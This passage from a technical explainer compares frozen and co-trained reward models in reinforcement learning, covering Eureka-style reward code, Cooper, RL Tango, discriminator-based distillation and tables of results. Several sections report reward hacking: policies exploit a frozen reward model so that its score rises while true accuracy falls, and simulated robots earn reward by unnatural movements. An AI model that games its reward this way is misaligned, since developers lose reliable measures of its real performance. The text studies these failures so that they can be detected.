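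The rounds may also never converge. The known convergence guarantee requires, among other things, that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally doesn't meet this condition. The fast actor in the one-step task violates it too, since changing $w$ from −0.001 to 0.001 moves the policy from −1 to 1. With the drift penalty in that example, the same change moves the policy by only 0.01.

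### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the reward as a program, then revise it based on what a policy learns from it. The program stays fixed while each policy trains, so the reward is the leader and the policy adapts to it.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, applied this method to 29 simulated robot tasks:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without its reward, and writes 16 reward programs.
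2. PPO trains a policy under each program that runs.
3. A fitness function supplied with the task scores the policies, for example by how often they succeed.
4. GPT-4 sees the best program, its fitness score and a record of how each part of its reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

The record in step 4 helps GPT-4 find the faulty part of a program. For example, a penalty for spinning that stays near zero throughout training has no effect and needs a larger weight or a different formula. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, the average normalised result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. The full method beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of all 29 tasks.

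This is the trial-and-error foresight described earlier for a proactive decision-maker, since the measured fitness already includes the policy's response to the reward. It requires a trusted way to judge the result, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka depends on performance measures that someone has already defined. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic record with written human feedback to teach a simulated humanoid to run. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting gait to that of the original Eureka policy, although the new policy ran somewhat slower.

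Later methods give the reviser other kinds of feedback. *RDA* (2026) analyses images of the robot's movements, because statistics about reward components don't show how a movement failed. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, starts with correlation scores for the candidate programs and uses results from trained policies only in later stages. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares many of these methods in a common framework.

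| Method | What the reviser sees |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Fitness and statistics for each reward component |
| CARD | The same, plus records of the policy's movements |
| RDA | A vision-language model's rating and written criticism |
| Text2Reward, interactive version | A person's written criticism |
| EvoNav | Correlation scores, then several performance measures |

### What a revision costs

Each Eureka revision takes up to 16 policy runs. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five iterations each, so one task could take 400 policy runs. A fast simulator makes this practical for robots. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) contrasts such methods, which need thousands of gradient updates after each call to the language model, with its own, which needs one trial. The tradeoff is lower peak performance.

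Language models would require much more compute. Wolf and colleagues' four rounds took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100, or nearly nine hours per round, for a policy of only 410 million parameters. At that rate, comparing 16 rewards would take about 140 hours per revision.

Testing fewer candidate reward programs is risky because their quality varies widely. In one Eureka run in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, eight programs written for the same button-pressing task gave success rates from 0% to 89%. Several successors to Eureka are designed to search more efficiently. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidates as a search tree, and *R^2E* (2026) gives parallel language-model calls different roles.

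However, more elaborate methods often add little. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices and found a clear benefit from only four, including a summary of the feedback and a longer history of earlier attempts. Later iterations also helped less, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

A search over reward programs can overoptimise the fitness score, just as a policy can overoptimise a reward model. In the same study, nine of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward. Two of the study's authors rated the videos and found all nine unnatural. Simple scripted policies earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the flaw was in the benchmark's reward. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed with more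 than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### What speaks for a fixed reward

Despite these failures, a fixed reward has practical advantages. The same reply gets the same score at the start and end of training, so developers can compare runs. The critic also doesn't have to relearn its predictions for a new reward model. If a run fails, developers can repeat it under the same conditions.

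Keeping the reward fixed while the policy learns also requires fewer labels. Wolf and colleagues used 4,000 comparisons over four rounds, while the earlier example of refitting at every step needed 3.2 million. This matters less when labels are quick to produce. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 they spent on computing.

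Developers can test a frozen reward model thoroughly before the policy trains against it. They can also read and debug reward code, which needs no calls to a language model during training (*Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks*, 2025). But an audit that covers only the initial policy's outputs may be a poor guide to what the policy will do later. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, recommends scoring the finished policy with both the verifier used in training and a panel of verifiers it never trained against. If only the training verifier's score has improved, the policy has probably exploited that verifier.

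The best case for a fixed reward is a task with an exact check. A program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution is as accurate on the policy's latest answers as on its first. Premise 2 of the argument for a fast reward model then doesn't apply, and refitting would add nothing. The check still covers only the answer, so it doesn't measure whether the explanation was clear. The walking robots also had exact rewards, computed from the simulator's state, but those rewards were a poor description of walking.

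### Slowing or stopping the policy

When a fixed reward has errors, developers can limit how far the policy optimizes it. A drift penalty moves the policy's best response closer to the reference model, while early stopping ends training before the policy reaches its best response.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was no better than stopping early. Policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score at a given KL divergence, but the penalty raised the trained reward model's score, which made the policy look better than it was. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. PPO also limits each update, which slows the policy without tying it to its starting point. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

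A penalty can also be too weak to prevent overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001, so a reply that became ten times as likely lost only 0.00023 points. Their policies could drift very far, which is useful for studying overoptimisation.

Early stopping doesn't require perfect timing. Without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps. Their formula then gives these results:

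| Steps, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.4 | 2 | 93% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | About 0% |

Stopping at half the ideal number of steps loses 15% of the gain, while training for twice the ideal number loses 39%, so developers who are unsure where the peak is should stop early.

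Developers still need independent evidence of where true quality peaks, because the frozen model's score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. Suppose people compare the policy's replies with the reference model's at 20 checkpoints, with 200 comparisons at each. The standard error of each win rate is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to find the exact peak. This takes 4,000 comparisons, as many as Wolf and colleagues used to train their reward models in all four rounds. Developers could add these comparisons to the next reward model's training data, but they would then need new ones to test the next policy fairly.

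Eureka had an easier option because it could measure fitness automatically. Ma and colleagues saved ten checkpoints from each final policy run and reported the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports four changes that helped, one of which was choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. That choice can protect against unstable training but can't detect overoptimisation. Run length also affects which reward the search selects. A reward program that works well for a million steps may have a flaw that the policy would find only after ten million, so developers who plan a longer final run should test the leading candidates at that length first.

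## Language-model reward models retrained alongside the policy

Developers can keep refitting the reward model, instead of freezing it, while the policy trains. In the experiments below, the labels for these refits come from known answers to maths problems, a record of which model wrote each reply, or another language model, rather than from people.

### Updating both models in every step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update the policy and the reward model once each in every training step. The reward model reads a maths problem, its known answer and the policy's solution, and estimates how likely the solution is to be correct. Each step goes as follows:

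1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. The policy learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes solutions with above-average scores more likely.
3. A rule-based checker finds a correct solution among the 16. An assistant language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer.
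4. The reward model trains to score the correct solution above the altered one.

The checker often rejects correct answers written in an unusual format. In a benchmark of maths solutions, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. It is therefore a good source of correct examples for the reward model, but it would penalise many of the policy's correct solutions.

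Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and compared three rewards. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The averages are recalculated from the five scores. The paper prints 38.9% for the frozen Qwen run, which doesn't match them.)

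In the Qwen run with a frozen reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, while accuracy on one benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. In the run that kept updating the reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

Updating the reward model prevented a collapse here. But the checker alone did almost as well, and the updated reward model received new checker labels that the frozen one didn't. The experiment therefore shows that updates with reliable labels help, but not how often they are needed. It is also unclear how the updates stopped the exploitation, since the assistant wrote the incorrect examples and the reward model never trained on the policy's own mistakes.

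### One verifier update for every three policy updates

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a policy alongside a verifier, a language model that judges each step of a maths solution in writing and then gives an overall verdict. The verifier is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when its overall verdict is correct, as checked against the known answer, and a smaller reward for following the required format, so nobody has to label individual steps.

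The verifier first trains alone for 40 steps. It then takes one step for every three policy steps, or about 67 during the policy's 200. Both models have about seven billion parameters and use the same learning rate and batch size. The policy's reward combines a check of its final answer with the verifier's judgments of the steps in its solution. In the main experiments, the weight on the verifier's judgments falls from 0.1 to 0.001, partly to limit reward hacking.

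After 200 policy steps, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer check alone. Some of these benchmarks are very small. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, rose from 10% to 20%, which is three more correct answers.

The method also beat PRIME, which updates a step-level reward model by supervised learning as the policy trains. Since both methods update their reward models, the advantage must come from something else, such as the verifier's written reasoning or its training by reinforcement learning.

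Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to reject every solution. If 230 of 256 solutions are wrong, rejecting them all is correct 90% of the time but gives the policy no guidance. *RL Tango* therefore weights correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of each group's size, which reduces the imbalance in this example from about 9:1 to 3:1. Without this correction, a faster verifier would probably just have learned to reject everything sooner.

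### Discriminators as reward models

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, with access only to its text. The student is the policy, and a discriminator serves as the reward model. For each prompt, the discriminator learns to score the teacher's reply above the student's, using the Bradley–Terry loss, while the student trains with GRPO to raise the scores of its own replies. Both update once per batch. As in a GAN, nobody has to label the replies, because it is already known which model wrote each one.

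Chi and colleagues also tested a fixed discriminator. They trained a student on the teacher's replies for one epoch, trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two more, and then froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps of training against it, the student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens (words or word fragments) that looked very different from the teacher's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept updating.

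This is a cleaner test of updating than Cooper's because both discriminators learned from the same kind of label. The fixed discriminator had trained closely on the student's starting behaviour, but that didn't keep it reliable once the student changed.

The updated version also produced better students than imitation alone. A 14-billion-parameter student averaged 52.1 when graded by GPT-4o after training with the discriminator, compared with 50.6 after imitation alone and 51.7 for the teacher. But Chi and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable reply lengths, so these scores might not reflect problems later in a run.

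The two models' starting points mattered too. Both normally warmed up by training on the teacher's replies for one epoch before the adversarial stage. With a seven-billion-parameter student, skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below imitation alone. Skipping the student's instead lowered it to 49.7. Chi and colleagues think the discriminator could then tell the student's replies from the teacher's too easily, as an overtrained discriminator can in a GAN.

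### Adding old replies to the discriminator's data

A discriminator that sees only the latest replies can forget mistakes that the student has stopped making. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. The student still trained only on its own new replies. The discriminator's batch size and number of steps stayed the same.

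To see what this changes, let $\tau(y\mid x)$ be the teacher's probability of writing reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $q(y\mid x)$ be how often that reply appears among the student replies in the discriminator's data. The best possible discriminator gives the score

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt. A reply scores well if the teacher writes it more often than the student data contain it.

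Suppose the teacher writes reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20%, and the old half of the data contains equal numbers of each. The table shows how much higher A scores than B. The first row is an example from the paper, and the others apply the same formula.

| Student's current share of A | Gap with new replies only | Gap with half old replies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 | 2.01 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.77 |
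| 95% | −1.56 | 0.42 |

Keeping old replies in the pool makes the score less sensitive to the student's latest behaviour. But the score also keeps rewarding A after the student matches or even overshoots the teacher, until newer replies replace the old ones.

Ma and colleagues prove that the pool reduces the average squared error of the scores if the squared bias it adds is smaller than the variance it removes. In their experiments with two students, three judges and four benchmarks, the pool raised average results by 1 to 2 percentage points. The discriminator's accuracy on new replies was also steadier, falling below chance once during training, compared with six times when the discriminator used only new replies.

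This is close to a controlled comparison of two speeds, because a longer data window slows the reward model without changing its learning rate or number of steps. However, the longer window also makes the data more varied, which may account for some of the benefit.

### Rubrics that change during training

The discriminators above learn by changing their parameters, but developers can also change a reward by rewriting a rubric. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), on-policy distillation requires evaluating the current student's replies. A fixed rubric can meet this requirement because it can score new replies. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* instead alternates between training the rubric writer and training the policy.

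A fixed rubric can stop providing a training signal as the policy improves. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria and all 16 replies to a prompt meet every one. The scores are identical, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. If a revision adds a ninth criterion that only four replies meet, those four get a normalised reward of 1.73 and the other 12 get −0.58.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when replies tie on everything else, a new criterion worth 0.1 points has the same effect as one worth 10. Giving the criterion a lower weight may therefore not introduce it gradually. Developers could instead apply the revised rubric to a tenth of the prompts at first and check how the replies change.

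### The missing comparison of speeds

Most of these experiments compare an updated reward model with a frozen one or with no learned reward. None of the papers' main experiments varies the speed ratio over a range of values while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show whether updating the reward model every step is better than updating it every tenth step.

A fair test would also have to fix the total number of labels. For example, developers could train the same policy for 1,024 steps in every run, with 8,192 new comparisons in total. One run could refit the reward model after each step with eight new comparisons, and others could refit it after every 4, 16 or 64 steps with 32, 128 or 512. Every run should also have the same total number of reward-model steps, so that more frequent refits don't give the reward model more training.

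### When retraining still fails

Even an updated reward model can lead the policy astray. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the alignment collapse described earlier to a policy gradient that treats the reward model as fixed. They express the missing part of the total derivative as a correction to each reply's score:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\;\mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters if a reply gets slightly more weight in the next fit. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the policy's average score fastest. The correction is positive if training the reward model on the reply would raise the policy's future scores, and negative if it would lower them.

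Calculating $\mathcal I$ exactly requires inverting an enormous matrix, so Gauthier and colleagues use a simpler correction. For a reward model trained on numerical labels, it is

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2$$

A reply loses points if its score is higher than its true usefulness $U$ and gains points if its score is lower. The squared gradient measures how strongly the reward model's parameters affect that reply's score.

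Since $U$ is normally unknown, a second version called lookahead estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered a reply's score from 7 to 5, the model had probably been overrating it, and the correction is −2 times a chosen weight. For comparisons between two replies, lookahead uses the change in the gap between their scores.

### The language-model experiment

Gauthier and colleagues tested both corrections on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a separate reward model in which only the final layer was trained. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short replies to one prompt. Standard training picked the reply with the highest score, while the other versions added a correction before picking. The policy then trained to make the chosen reply more likely, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that reply and a reference reply. Both models were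 updated once every four rounds.

A frozen language model, the oracle, labeled the comparisons. The version with the simpler correction also used the oracle's preferences to choose among the eight replies, but lookahead did not. A separate language model compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate, without ties |
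|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with oracle vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with oracle vs lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is the fairer test of foresight because it uses no extra labels when choosing replies. It is also much weaker, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided). All the training runs used the same random seed, so the p-values don't account for variation between seeds.

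The larger gain may have other causes. The oracle was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it preferred replies to which it assigned higher probability. Using its preferences to choose replies may therefore have kept the policy close to its starting point, much like a KL penalty. A useful control would be to add the oracle's preference directly to the score, without any correction for foresight.

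The judge also had instructions to penalise confident falsehoods, which may favour cautious answers. In one of the paper's selected examples, the model given standard training correctly said that vaccines don't permanently alter DNA, while the version with the oracle declined to answer. All three versions scored close to 49% on a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### The schedule or the missing term?

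Updating the reward model faster would help if the failure came mainly from the update schedule, but not if it came only from the missing term. The paper's two small simulations help distinguish these explanations.

In the simpler simulation, an output is a list of 50 numbers. True usefulness reaches its maximum of 10 when the first three numbers are 2 and the rest are 0. The reward model is linear, so it can only favour moving further in some direction and cannot represent a peak. Standard training failed even though the policy took only one step for each reward-model step.

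In this simulation, the reward model could learn quickly relative to the policy. One update at the most useful output would remove about 12% of the reward model's error there, while one policy step covers only 0.4% of the distance to the policy's best response.

A calculation not in the paper shows what would happen with an even faster reward model. Suppose the output already points in the right direction and has length $s$. The best length is then $\sqrt{12}$, about 3.46. After each policy step, the reward model instantly refits, using the smallest weights that score the current output correctly. The policy also incurs the simulation's penalty of $0.1s^2$ for long outputs.

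| Policy's gradient | Final length | True usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial derivative, with the reward model's weights held fixed | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| Total derivative | 3.35 | 9.96 |

The policy that treats the reward model as fixed goes past the peak because, as in the one-step task, the score is right at the current output but its slope is wrong. Making the reward model learn faster can't fix this, since it already responds instantly. The whole difference comes from the term this policy leaves out, which is how the reward model responds to changes in the policy.

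Gauthier and colleagues prove a related result for the reverse order, in which the policy jumps to its best response and the reward model takes small steps. If the reward model's weights don't decay, its learning rate cancels out of the equation for the final length, and the outcome is the same as in the first row.

Their correction succeeded in this simulation, but that result is less informative because the correction used the true usefulness, $U$, directly. Adding the correction with weight $\gamma$ changes the score from $r$ to $(1-k)r+kU$, where $k=\gamma\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$. At the most useful output, $k$ is 1.2, so the policy mostly optimises $U$.

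The other simulation used a neural-network reward model and 15 policy steps per round. The paper gives the reward model's learning rate but not its number of steps per round, so the speed ratio is unknown. Gauthier and colleagues varied the reward model and its data, with five random seeds for each setting, but never varied the number of policy steps.

| Change to standard training | Result |
|---|---|
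| Two hidden layers of 256 units instead of 32 | Failure largely disappeared |
| Latest 500 outputs instead of 50 | No consistent improvement |
| All outputs since the start | Policy approached the best output |

These improvements happened without the missing term and with the same 15 policy steps, so omitting the term isn't enough to cause failure by itself. Omitting it does more harm when the reward model cannot represent the true usefulness or has lost the data it needs.

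Keeping all the data also made the reward model less responsive to recent behaviour. Each round added five outputs, which were a tenth of the 50-output pool but only one in 4,000 of the full history by the final round. Keeping the full history still helped here, perhaps because the old outputs showed where usefulness rose and fell.

The experiment still can't completely separate the effect of the schedule from that of the missing term. Separating them would require running 1, 5, 15 and 50 policy steps per round, each with and without the correction, using a reward model large enough to represent the peak. If the standard version worked at one step and failed at 15, the schedule would be an important part of the problem.

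### Signs that the speed is wrong

The clearest sign that a reward model is updating too slowly is that its scores rise while the policy's outputs do worse on fresh, independent labels. In Cooper's run with a frozen reward model, the reward was near 1 while benchmark accuracy fell, so the reward alone would have looked like success.

If a reward model updates too fast, its scores may swing between refits and it may forget old cases. The policy then keeps adjusting to the latest fit. When Ma and colleagues' discriminator trained only on new replies, it fell below chance several times, meaning it rated the student above the teacher more often than not.

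Developers can log five things to tell these problems apart:

| What to log | Reward model too slow | Reward model too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average score and fresh independent labels | Score rises while labels get worse | Score swings more than the labels do |
| Accuracy on new comparisons before training on them | Falls as the policy moves away from the last fit | Jumps up and down between refits |
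| Accuracy on a fixed set of old comparisons | Usually stays high | Falls as the model forgets |
| Scores of the same replies before and after a refit | Recent replies lose many points | Changes often reverse at the next refit |
| Reply length and other simple features | Drift in one direction | Reverse direction after refits |

No single measurement is enough to judge a reward model that is retrained alongside the policy. Cooper's updated reward model kept an accuracy of about 89.7% on a fixed benchmark, which is good evidence that it hadn't forgotten earlier cases. But a frozen reward model's accuracy on that benchmark would also stay constant, even while a policy was exploiting the model, so stable accuracy doesn't rule out exploitation.

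Scoring the same replies with the old and new reward models separates the policy's progress from changes in the scoring. Let $\bar r_t(\pi)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$'s replies under reward model $t$, minus the average score of a fixed set of stored replies. Subtracting the stored replies' average removes shifts in the arbitrary zero point. The change from one refit to the next is then

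$$\bar r_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1})-\bar r_t(\pi_t)=\underbrace{\bar r_t(\pi_{t+1})-\bar r_t(\pi_t)}_{\text{policy's gain under old scores}}+\underbrace{\bar r_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1})-\bar r_t(\pi_{t+1})}_{\text{change in the scoring}}$$

If the policy gains 0.5 points under the old reward model and the refit then lowers its score by 0.45, the policy probably trained for too long between refits. If the policy gains only 0.05 points per round while successive refits shift the scores by +0.4 and then −0.4, the reward model is probably reacting too strongly to each batch.

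Small batches can produce similar swings by chance. If a reward model's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error on 64 comparisons is 5.4 percentage points, so a reading of 65% is not unusual. Developers should combine several batches before changing the speed and collect enough fresh labels to detect a real decline.

The earlier held-out test for missing capacity also helps here. If the reward model is inaccurate on new comparisons before a refit but accurate on held-out comparisons from the same policy afterwards, refitting more often may help. If it is accurate on those held-out comparisons but has become less accurate on old comparisons that are still valid, developers should keep more old data in the pool before trying a smaller learning rate.
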